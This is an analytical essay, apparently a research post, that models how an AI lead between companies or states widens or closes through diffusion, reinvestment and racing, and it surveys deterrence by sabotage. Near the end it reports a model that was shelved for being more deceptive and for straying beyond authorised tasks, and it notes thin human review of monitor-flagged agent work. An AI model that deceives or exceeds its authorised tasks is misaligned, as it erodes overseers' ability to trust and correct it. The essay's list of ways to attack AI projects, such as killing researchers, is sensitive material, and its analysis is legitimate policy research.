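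Gan assumes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, so the factor is 2, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13. The remaining figures in this example follow from Gan's constant-speed formulas. If the leader gains ten points a month, the follower is 60 points behind and also gains ten a month, about two from its own research and eight from diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower makes up 41 points in the first six months and needs another six for the last 19. Without diffusion, it would need about 29 months to catch up.

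The model implies, oddly, that the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months if the leader keeps going, but in 12 if the leader stops. This makes some sense for distillation, since a stronger AI model is a better teacher. It makes less sense for copying a technique, because the follower can study a fixed target for as long as it likes. If the last part of the gap is no harder to copy than the first, the true catch-up time would be closer to six months.

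### If the leader keeps moving

Now let the leader advance at a constant speed ν (nu). While the leader is faster than the follower, the gap widens, and a wider gap gives the follower more to learn, which speeds it up. The gap stops changing when both move at the same speed, at

(ν − a) / δ

Dividing by the leader's speed gives the calendar lag, (1 − a/ν)/δ. This lag cannot exceed 1/δ, about seven and a half months in the example, however fast the leader goes.

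The limit is easiest to understand for a follower that does no research of its own. Its level is an average of the leader's past levels, weighted toward recent ones, and the weighted average age of those levels is 1/δ months. Once the starting positions no longer matter, the limit also holds if the leader keeps accelerating, because the leader's recent gains raise the average above the leader's level 1/δ months ago.

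The table shows where the example would settle after various changes.

| Change | Capability gap (points) | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time if the leader then stops (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Leader three times as fast | 211 | 7 | 20 |
| Leader and follower's own research three times as fast | 180 | 6 | 12 |
| Leader, follower's own research and diffusion three times as fast | 60 | 2 | 4 |
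| Diffusion halved | 120 | 12 | 24 |
| Leader three times as fast and diffusion halved | 421 | 14 | 41 |

In this model, the capability gap depends mainly on the leader's speed, while the lag depends mainly on diffusion. If the leader triples its speed, the gap becomes three and a half times as wide, but the lag grows by only one month. A follower could therefore stay about seven months behind throughout a takeoff and still end up too far behind in capability to check the leader by matching its systems.

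The gap stays at 60 points if everything, including diffusion, speeds up together. Kokotajlo's corrected argument about leaks also depends on whether diffusion keeps pace with research. Distillation might speed up along with research even if other leaks did not, because AI systems can do much of the work.

Anthropic hopes to lock in a 12- to 24-month lead over China. In the example, cutting the follower's own research, even to nothing, could not push the lag past seven and a half months. If both sides' own research stayed the same, diffusion would have to fall by half for a 12-month lag and by three-quarters for a 24-month lag. In this model, chip controls could produce a lead that long only if they also made distillation harder, which Anthropic expects them to do.

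The lag also takes time to settle, and at first it falls even though the gap is growing. When the leader triples its speed, the follower immediately starts learning more, while it is still covering ground that the leader covered slowly. After four months the gap has doubled, but the lag has fallen from six months to about four. Someone who watched only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up. Many of the lags researchers have measured date from 2026, when Anthropic's progress was accelerating, so this effect could explain part of the followers' apparent closeness.

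### When the follower overtakes

A leader can slow down a lot without losing its place. The follower stops gaining from diffusion once it draws level, so it can pass only if its own research is faster than the leader's. In the example, the leader has to drop below two points a month, a fifth of its usual speed, and stay there long enough for the follower to pass.

Even a smaller slowdown would reduce how long the leader could later stop before the follower caught up. If the leader moved at half its usual speed, the gap would shrink to 22 points, and the follower could close it in under seven months.

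In the full version of Gan's model, research accelerates. The capability scale runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Research becomes ten times as productive over that range. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so growth in compute alone doubles the pace every year. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1, about 15 for the first half and three for the second.

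The model matches a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time only if diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research then runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Gan's formulas imply that without diffusion, this follower would need about 20 months to catch up. That is less than in the constant-speed example because the follower's compute grows over that time.

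Because research pace rises with the square root of compute, the leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7% of its usual research compute. Gan assumes the leader normally uses half of its total compute for capability research, so it keeps its lead indefinitely if it devotes at least 0.86% of the total to that research. In one of Gan's simulations the leader devotes only 0.5%, and the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

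A follower that overtakes the leader may not stay ahead. In another simulation, the leader pauses for three years while the follower carries on. The follower passes it after 12 months but then has nobody to learn from. The leader, whose compute has kept growing, restarts and still finishes first, in month 40. But the follower would have had the better systems for about two years, which could be long enough to use them.

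Gan also compares ways to lengthen the 12-month catch-up time. Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. In Gan's comparison, the first change represents better security for algorithms, and the other two represent restrictions on hardware. Gan does not compare what each would cost or whether anyone could achieve it.

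### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the lag, the catch-up time and the length of the takeoff from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post proposing ways for the US government to slow its own AI companies. The group had spent "the better part of a week" on the ideas. It estimated that China was four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It offered the 18-month takeoff only as an example.

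The length of the takeoff matters little here. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and refits the model, diffusion supplies 82% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%.

The range of four to eight months agrees with most of the measured lags. Nobody has measured the catch-up time, because no leader has stopped. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls it the forward-looking gap and points out that it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States has room to slow down for a while, and a long catch-up time would support that argument.

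The results depend heavily on these guesses, because Gan infers the importance of diffusion from their ratio. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a raw lead of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and a raw lead of eight months implies 58%. If the leader tripled its speed, the lag would hardly change in the first case but would rise from eight months to nearly 12 in the second, so diffusion would only partly determine the lag there.

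Chip estimates suggest that the follower does more of its own research than Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. China therefore had about a fifth as many, which by Gan's square-root rule would support research at about 45% of the American pace. In another of Gan's scenarios, a follower with the same six-month lag does its own research at 42% of the leader's pace and catches up in 7.6 months.

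Chip counts are a rough guide to research, since both countries also use chips to serve customers, and Chinese researchers may get less out of each chip. China's share may also have fallen since 2024. But if Chinese developers rely more on their own research, an American pause could be safe for only about eight months instead of 12, and blocking distillation would slow them less than Gan's main case implies.

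### Whether diffusion would hold up

Raman and colleagues come closest to measuring δ. They found that developers improve most where they trail, but this finding does not convert into a monthly share of the overall gap, and it may not reflect diffusion. In Gan's equation, a follower gains equally from being weak itself and from having a strong rival, since both widen the gap. When Raman and colleagues separated the two, they found that developers improved where they were weak themselves, and that a stronger rival did not explain the gains.

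Raman and colleagues also offer a theory in which followers catch up without copying anyone. Returns to investment diminish, so a developer that is behind in some skill can improve it more easily than one that is ahead. If this is the main reason followers catch up, closing off the leader's knowledge would slow them less than Gan's equation implies. But research feedback could weaken this effect, because it makes further gains easier for whoever has the best systems.

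The equation also assumes that the follower can learn from everything the leader has, including unreleased models. If the follower could learn only from released models, and the leader released each one three months after finishing it, the follower would settle six months behind the released models and nine months behind the leader's best model.

If the leader stopped releasing models and nothing else leaked, the lag would no longer have a limit. In the constant-speed example, the follower would reach the level of the last released model after a year and would then have only its own research to build on. After two years it would be nearly 22 months behind, and the lag would still be growing.

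Some knowledge already stays inside companies. Mertens and colleagues conclude from differences in developers' efficiency that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up with the frontier, treats new algorithms as available to everyone. It acknowledges that secrecy could slow catch-up substantially, but not prevent it in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Catching up in the long run would help a follower little if the takeoff lasts 18 months.

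A leader could strengthen its position by slowing down if it used the time to improve security. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state, so racing to superhuman AI might give China the same systems almost immediately. Slowing down would also leave Chinese companies weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. In the worked example, halving diffusion adds six months to the lag, while tripling the leader's speed adds one month.

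### Whether the follower can use what it copies

Gan's diffusion term does not depend on the follower's compute, though innovations like the transformer help a developer less when it has less compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the results to larger ones. They estimate that methods introduced since 2012 reduced the compute needed about 3,360-fold for a developer training at the scale of 2023's large models, but perhaps only 20-fold for one using 10^16 operations, about a millionth as much compute.

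Most of the difference came from switching to the transformer and better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Most of the other improvements tested helped about equally at every scale. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore lose much less than these figures suggest, though the size of the loss would depend on which ideas it copied. The follower would also have more trouble telling which ideas were worth copying, because the most valuable ones can show only modest gains in small tests.

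In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps modeled a similar problem with countries. In their model, a poorer country closes a fixed share of its technological gap with the leader each year, and that share depends on education. Gan's equation uses the same kind of diffusion. The poorer country in their model always ends up growing as fast as the leader, though at a lower level.

In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared a model in which the follower closes a constant share of the gap each period with a logistic model, in which the share shrinks as the follower falls further behind. In the logistic model, a country at half the leader's level closes half the usual share of the gap, and a country at a tenth of the leader's level closes a tenth of the usual share. Distant technologies may be hard to adopt because the follower lacks the skills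 or equipment they require.

This small change can determine whether a follower keeps up. Suppose the leader's technology improves by 10% a month, the follower's own research adds 2%, and δ is 0.12. The follower settles at 60% of the leader's level with a fixed share and at 33% in the logistic model. If the leader then speeds up to 20% a month, the follower with a fixed share settles at 40%. The logistic follower can grow by at most 14% a month, 2% from its own research and 12% from diffusion, so it falls behind without limit in both capability and time.

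Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the logistic model. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. In 1995, only four countries were below that year's threshold.

Unlike countries with almost no schooling, the leading Chinese developers have plenty of skilled researchers. But they might lack the compute to train and run what they copy, or AIs that can do research well enough to understand methods the leader's AI invented. If diffusion in AI follows the logistic model, a follower that has kept up for years could fall too far behind to catch up once research feedback made the leader fast enough, even if the leader became no more secretive. Followers with more compute and better AI researchers would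 be the least likely to fall that far behind.

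## A model of a lead that grows through the economy

A follower can lose ground economically even if its AI is as good as the leader's. If the leader has, say, ten times as many chips to run its AI models and uses those models in far more of its businesses, it will earn more, and it can spend the extra income on more chips. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when a lead like this keeps growing and when it fades.

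The title is Sytsma's term for a lead in income that feedback has made impossible for the follower to close. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn that lead into military or political control.

### Technology, deployment and hardware

The model has two economies in which AI can do any work a person can. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.

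Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Doubling the gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one, and doubling it again makes the lead sixteenfold.

The gaps change according to three equations:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

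dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast the technology gap widens by itself (above zero) or closes through diffusion (below zero) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
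| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a higher income adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |

The expression min(Δz, Δh) means the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. If it tries to deploy more than that, the term with τ brings deployment back down.

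The income gap, Δy, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If the leader has twice the technology and twice the deployment but no more capital per person, its income is about 2.6 times the follower's. This rises to four times once investment has adjusted to the higher productivity. Slow investment therefore delays the income gap, but Sytsma shows that it cannot stop a technology gap that is already growing by itself.

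### What makes the lead grow

The simplest cause of a growing lead is a λx above zero. This coefficient combines research feedback, which widens the technology gap, with diffusion, which narrows it. Without diffusion, λx would be above zero whenever p in the growth law is above 1. If λx is 0.5, the technology gap doubles every 1.4 years, even without any contribution from deployment or hardware. With the ranges Sytsma uses for the other coefficients, the lead always grows if λx is above zero.

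The lead can also grow when λx is below zero, if AI improves through use. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. It adds ρ to the deployment gap each year, so the deployment gap settles where its own decay cancels this, at ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment gap of that size adds β times as much to the technology gap each year. The lead grows if this addition exceeds what diffusion removes, which happens when

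βρ > λx λz

Sytsma illustrates this with a case called the "development flywheel", in which β and ρ are both 0.9 and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so learning from deployment easily overcomes diffusion. With enough hardware, the gaps would double every year.

But hardware would soon run short. In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the hardware gap would grow to only about 22% of the deployment gap. From then on, deployment can grow only as fast as hardware, and the lead depends on how much income the leader reinvests. It grows if

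βμ > λx (λh + μ)

This still holds in the flywheel case, by 0.09 to 0.02, but the gaps now double only every four and a half years.

Both routes require β to be above zero, and nobody has measured it. *Echo* (2026) claims that wide use exposes a model to specialised business problems that internet data lacks. A model that handles these better attracts more users, who supply more data. The paper is promoting its own method of training AI agents on users' corrections. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes instead that experience makes it cheaper for a business to adapt a model but does not improve the underlying model. That kind of learning would help AI spread through the leader's economy, but β would be zero and neither loop would run.

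The evidence about reinvestment is better. Sytsma bases the range for μ on the share of national income a country might invest in AI infrastructure each year. The range runs from 0.3%, about the level of world spending on cloud computing in 2025, to 10%, a wartime level. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that such investment in the United States will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. On Sytsma's scale, that is a μ of about 0.036.

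The difference in μ greatly changes how large β must be for the lead to grow. If diffusion is moderate, with λx and λh both at −0.15, a μ of 0.1 requires a β above 0.075. At a μ of 0.036, β has to be above about 0.48, near the middle of Sytsma's range. At 0.003, it would have to be above 7, far higher than any value in the simulations.

Reinvestment in practice also differs from the model because companies can spend more than they earn. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed 800 billion dollars in 2026, which would be the first time it exceeded their combined operating cash flow. They make up the difference with leases, joint ventures and debt. A leader can therefore build hardware before it has the income to pay for it, as long as lenders expect the income to come. If lenders lose confidence, construction could slow while the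 leader's technology is still ahead.

Chip production may also limit a company's reinvestment. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world total has grown. Within a few years, they may use so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does. But by then, less would be left for followers to buy.

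### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from the ranges in the table. In each run the leader had a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. Investment adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the gaps closed in about 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 62%. At that point, a leader that put a tenth of its income into AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income each year. In the remaining runs the gap was growing by the model's criteria, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

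Self-improving technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 82 runs that reached it without such technology, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone. If hardware were plentiful, the flywheel condition would hold in roughly 85% of the draws with λx below zero. The flywheel is therefore rare in this model mainly because the leader runs out of hardware, and seldom because learning is too weak.

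In a shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about ten years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years. Reinvestment would therefore matter much less in an 18-month takeoff. Sytsma cites sources saying a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, so a leader could hardly begin to turn income into new chip production before such a takeoff was over.

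A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. When investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%. The gaps closed in 20% of runs with the shorter head start and 22% with the longer one.

This result comes from the form of the equations. Once the head start has faded, multiplying every gap by ten also multiplies every rate of change by ten. A bigger lead then reaches any given size sooner, but it does not switch from shrinking to growing. The simulations therefore cannot show whether a real lead becomes self-sustaining once it passes a certain size.

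### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma draws λx from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. About 62% of runs therefore start with a positive λx, which means that technology improves itself, and the lead grows in all of those runs. Most leads grew and nearly all the extreme cases involved self-improvement, which is unsurprising given this range. Sytsma says that the results are not forecasts.

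About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a λx above zero, and 1,942 of these, or about 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who gave self-improving technology a 20% chance but accepted the rest of the model would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, compared with 51% in the simulations.

The upper end of the range is also doubtful. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress, assuming that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after diffusion. Under these assumptions, the leader's technology grows faster than the follower's by about 0.5 a year in logarithms.

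But a steady difference in growth rates adds the same amount to the gap every year, as φ does. Sytsma instead uses the figure for λx, which the equation multiplies by the gap, so the difference in growth rates increases as the gap widens. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good, a steady difference of 0.5 a year makes it 100 times as good in about eight years, while a λx of 0.5 does so in under four. The simulations may therefore include many explosions that are faster than the estimates behind them imply.

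### Intervening after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by acting late. For each run that reached a hundredfold gap, the follower adopted a policy when the leader's income was five times its own and kept it until year 20.

"Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips and restrictions on the supplies it needs to build more. In its strong form, it cuts β and μ by 30%, makes hardware shortages 60% more restrictive, and lowers λx by 0.06 and λh by 0.03. "Ecosystem containment" represents measures such as technical standards and procurement rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It mainly weakens the link from better technology to wider deployment.

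| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap averted with self-improving technology | Hundredfold gap averted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

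Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several links in the same loop. It does little against self-improving technology, partly because it lowers λx only from 0.30 to 0.24, and the lead still grows. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 might have done much better, though it is hard to say what that policy would be. Faster copying is one possibility, since λx also includes diffusion, but Sytsma did not test it.

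The 92.8% is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs and counts a gap as averted if it had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. Some of those gaps may only have been delayed. In the few runs where the gap did reach a hundredfold despite strong denial, the policy delayed it by nearly seven years on average.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Timing does matter in the runs with self-improving technology, where strong denial averted about 25% of hundredfold gaps if it began early, but only 11.5% if it began at a fivefold income gap. The evidence for the conclusion is weaker in the other runs. Strong denial worked about equally well there from any of the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

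### Whether a weaker party could carry it out

Full-stack denial resembles what the United States is doing to China more than anything China could do in return. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and a follower with so small a share cannot ration the leader's chips.

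But it may control some of the materials that go into them. China restricted exports of certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls that October. It then suspended some of the controls under a deal with the United States, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, its general ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. It still bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

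In Sytsma's equations, cutting off such materials would lower μ and raise τ. That could help against a lead that depends on new hardware, but it would do much less against one that comes from better algorithms running on chips the leader already has.

The leader would also have time to respond. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that no country can make advanced chips alone, so a sudden end to trade would be very costly. But it argues that a leader with more than half of world output could accept a temporary loss, or gradually learn to do without its rivals' goods. Merely threatening to end trade might also win the leader better terms. If a follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, its controls may be much less effective. They would also reduce the follower's own exports and might provoke retaliation, and Sytsma's model includes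 neither effect.

The follower would first have to recognise whether the lead was self-reinforcing, since a fivefold gap can open even when it is not. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models poorer countries that automate their economies exactly as the richest do, but ten years later. If AI steadily accelerates growth in the leading economies, then after 25 years the delay alone leaves average incomes in the poorer countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

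The gap then depends on growth at the frontier. If that growth slows, the poorer countries catch up. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap may remain at about fivefold, and if frontier growth keeps accelerating, the gap explodes. The countries in this model are much poorer than China, which Coefficient Giving counts as a leading economy, but any follower that looked only at incomes would face the same ambiguity. Sytsma recommends also watching how fast deployment and hardware investment grow, and how much models improve through use, to better judge whether feedback is driving the lead.

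### Copying, trade and alliances

Sytsma's model gives more extreme results because its coefficients are constant. The follower closes the same share of the gap however wide it is, as in Gan's diffusion term. But a follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges that if the follower closed a larger share of the gap as it widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size.

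How large the gap becomes depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for every unit that the technology gap widens. Without help from deployment, the gap stops growing at 2, when the leader's technology is about seven times as good. If the coefficients were constant, the gap would grow without limit.

Catch-up could also weaken. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong repeated Kokotajlo's point that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. Benhabib and Spiegel's finding that the most distant followers learn more slowly also suggests this. So the direction of the model's error is uncertain, although no real lead can grow forever at the rates in the model.

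A wide hardware gap may matter less as AI improves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes an argument that, on tests with a maximum possible score, a developer that never increases its spending on training compute still eventually nears the maximum, because it gets better chips and algorithms each year. It just gets there later than a developer that spends more every year. This could narrow the difference in what each side's AI can do, but it would not narrow the difference in how many copies each can run, which is what the hardware gap limits in Sytsma's model.

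Sytsma also leaves out trade between the two economies, which could favour followers. Forethought expects AI companies in the leading country to compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Foreign manufacturers would use the leader's AI to build new machines in their own countries, spreading much of the technology there. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Those companies might oppose it, and voters might object to shutting out friendly democracies. Forethought thinks a country could still outgrow the rest of the world, but probably only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

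Alliances could change the outcome even more. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If larger economies grew faster, as they might once AI can do most work, the other countries could form a trading bloc three times the size of the United States and outgrow it. To prevent this, the United States would first have to raise its own share above half. Forethought considers this plausible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so an alliance could also help the leader outgrow everyone else.

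## What rivals and states can do without catching up

A follower that cannot match the leader's AI or economy may still be able to check the leader. A rival company can win over the leader's customers with a cheaper product. A rival state can threaten the leader's data centres, withhold parts it needs, or agree with it to pause. Whether these options still work when someone tries them depends on what the leader's systems can do by then.

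### How a second supplier limits prices and terms

Suppose a customer has a job worth $50 and a follower's model can do it for $10. The leader's model does it a little better, so the result is worth $56. The leader can charge at most $16, because at any higher price the customer gains more by using the follower's model. If the follower's model could not do the job at all, the leader could charge up to $56.

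The limit therefore depends on how far the follower trails in a particular job. A follower that is far behind at research may still do routine accounting well enough to keep the price of accounting down. It needs enough chips to serve the leader's customers, and those customers must be able to switch without much expense. If they can switch, the leader will also find it harder to impose terms they dislike, such as a ban on building competing products.

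Customers have no such influence over a model that the leader does not sell. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the leading companies now acknowledge that their internal agents are the frontier of AI. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent work for every workday of human work.

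A rival can still hurt the leader's internal research by taking away the sales that pay for it, unless investors or a government will pay instead.

### Why close rivals speed the leader up

The rivals that hold down the leader's prices also give it a reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies during a takeoff. Each decides how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. The company that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three.

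When the three companies race, each puts half its compute into capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a rule binding all three maximised their joint payoff, they would put 0.06% of their compute into this research. The takeoff would then last 69 months and have a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The difference arises because a company that slows down loses some of its chance of the prize, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk. The three companies together lose nothing by slowing down equally, since one of them wins the prize anyway. If the prize did not depend on speed, the takeoff would last 55 months even without a common rule.

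Companies would rush less if they had fewer rivals. The takeoff lasts nearly 28 months with two companies racing and under 15 with four. But a moderate lead would barely reduce the leader's incentive to hurry. By Gan's formulas, a company a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. Relative to expected payoff, gaining another month is worth about 84% as much to that company as to one in a three-way tie. With a three-year lead, it is worth about 25% as much.

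These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. With a 25% risk of catastrophe instead, the formulas imply that a takeoff under a common rule would last about 48 months. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, although the risk should be higher in a rapid takeoff than in general. The model also omits what companies earn from customers along the way, so it can't be used to weigh lower prices against greater haste. Its more reliable result is that companies competing for a prize go faster than they would if they chose their pace together.

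This pressure could disappear if every company published its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Even a few months' delay would restore part of the incentive to race, and foreign rivals would also learn from the published findings.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition also pushes companies to remove people from research. Since the steps left to humans limit overall speed, automating each one brings a larger gain than the last. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing those waits could make the sessions up to five times as fast without a better model. A company with no rivals would also want that speedup, but one that fears permanently losing the lead has more reason to remove people before its oversight is ready. Human oversight is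 already thin. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and staff review about 50.

### OpenAI's restraint over GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold back in a close race. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

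OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic at the time, so a delay risked losing customers. The stated reason for the delay was OpenAI's own standard. Reuters published the story the day before six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary anyway, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

Outside pressure may still have helped. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions can drive customers to a rival and bring lawsuits and regulation. Competition can therefore discourage faults that customers would notice, though it protects less against faults in a model that only the company's own researchers use.

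The restraint was also brief, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Shelving a public release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally. A company that slowed its research unilaterally would give up much more and might achieve little. In Gan's model, if one company cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

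### Threatening to sabotage the leader

States can use force as well as compete. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a superpower would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger its survival. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

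A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to strike back afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state stops the dangerous project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare the MAIM approach to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

A state can attack a leading AI project without having equally good AI. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists ways to attack such a project, including cyberattacks and covert damage to cables and grid connections. The more extreme options include killing leading researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason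 than China to use such methods, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

The attacker needs to know which projects are dangerous, how far along they are and where their computers are. The leader has to believe that the attacker knows this and will act. Spies could supply much of this information at first. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and other verification to replace some of the spying later, partly so that states do not attack by mistake.

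#### Seeing the danger in time

AI progress is more gradual than a nuclear attack, which is a single event that nobody could miss. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that makes nuclear deterrence work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

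Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They add that a vague line can still deter. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test which attacks would qualify. A state could also begin with minor sabotage to show where its limits are.

This reply shows that deterrence does not need a precise threshold, but a rival still has to choose when to act. Claude already leads about a quarter of the research at Anthropic, though it is not fully autonomous in any task. A rival that waited for full autonomy might act too late, but attacking now would risk war over a company's ordinary work. The leader could also advance in steps too small to provoke an attack.

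The speed of takeoff makes the choice harder. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks AI-run research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that in most projections it would take months to years, which would give rivals time to respond. But even a takeoff of many months may end quickly. In Gan's, half the progress comes in the last three months.

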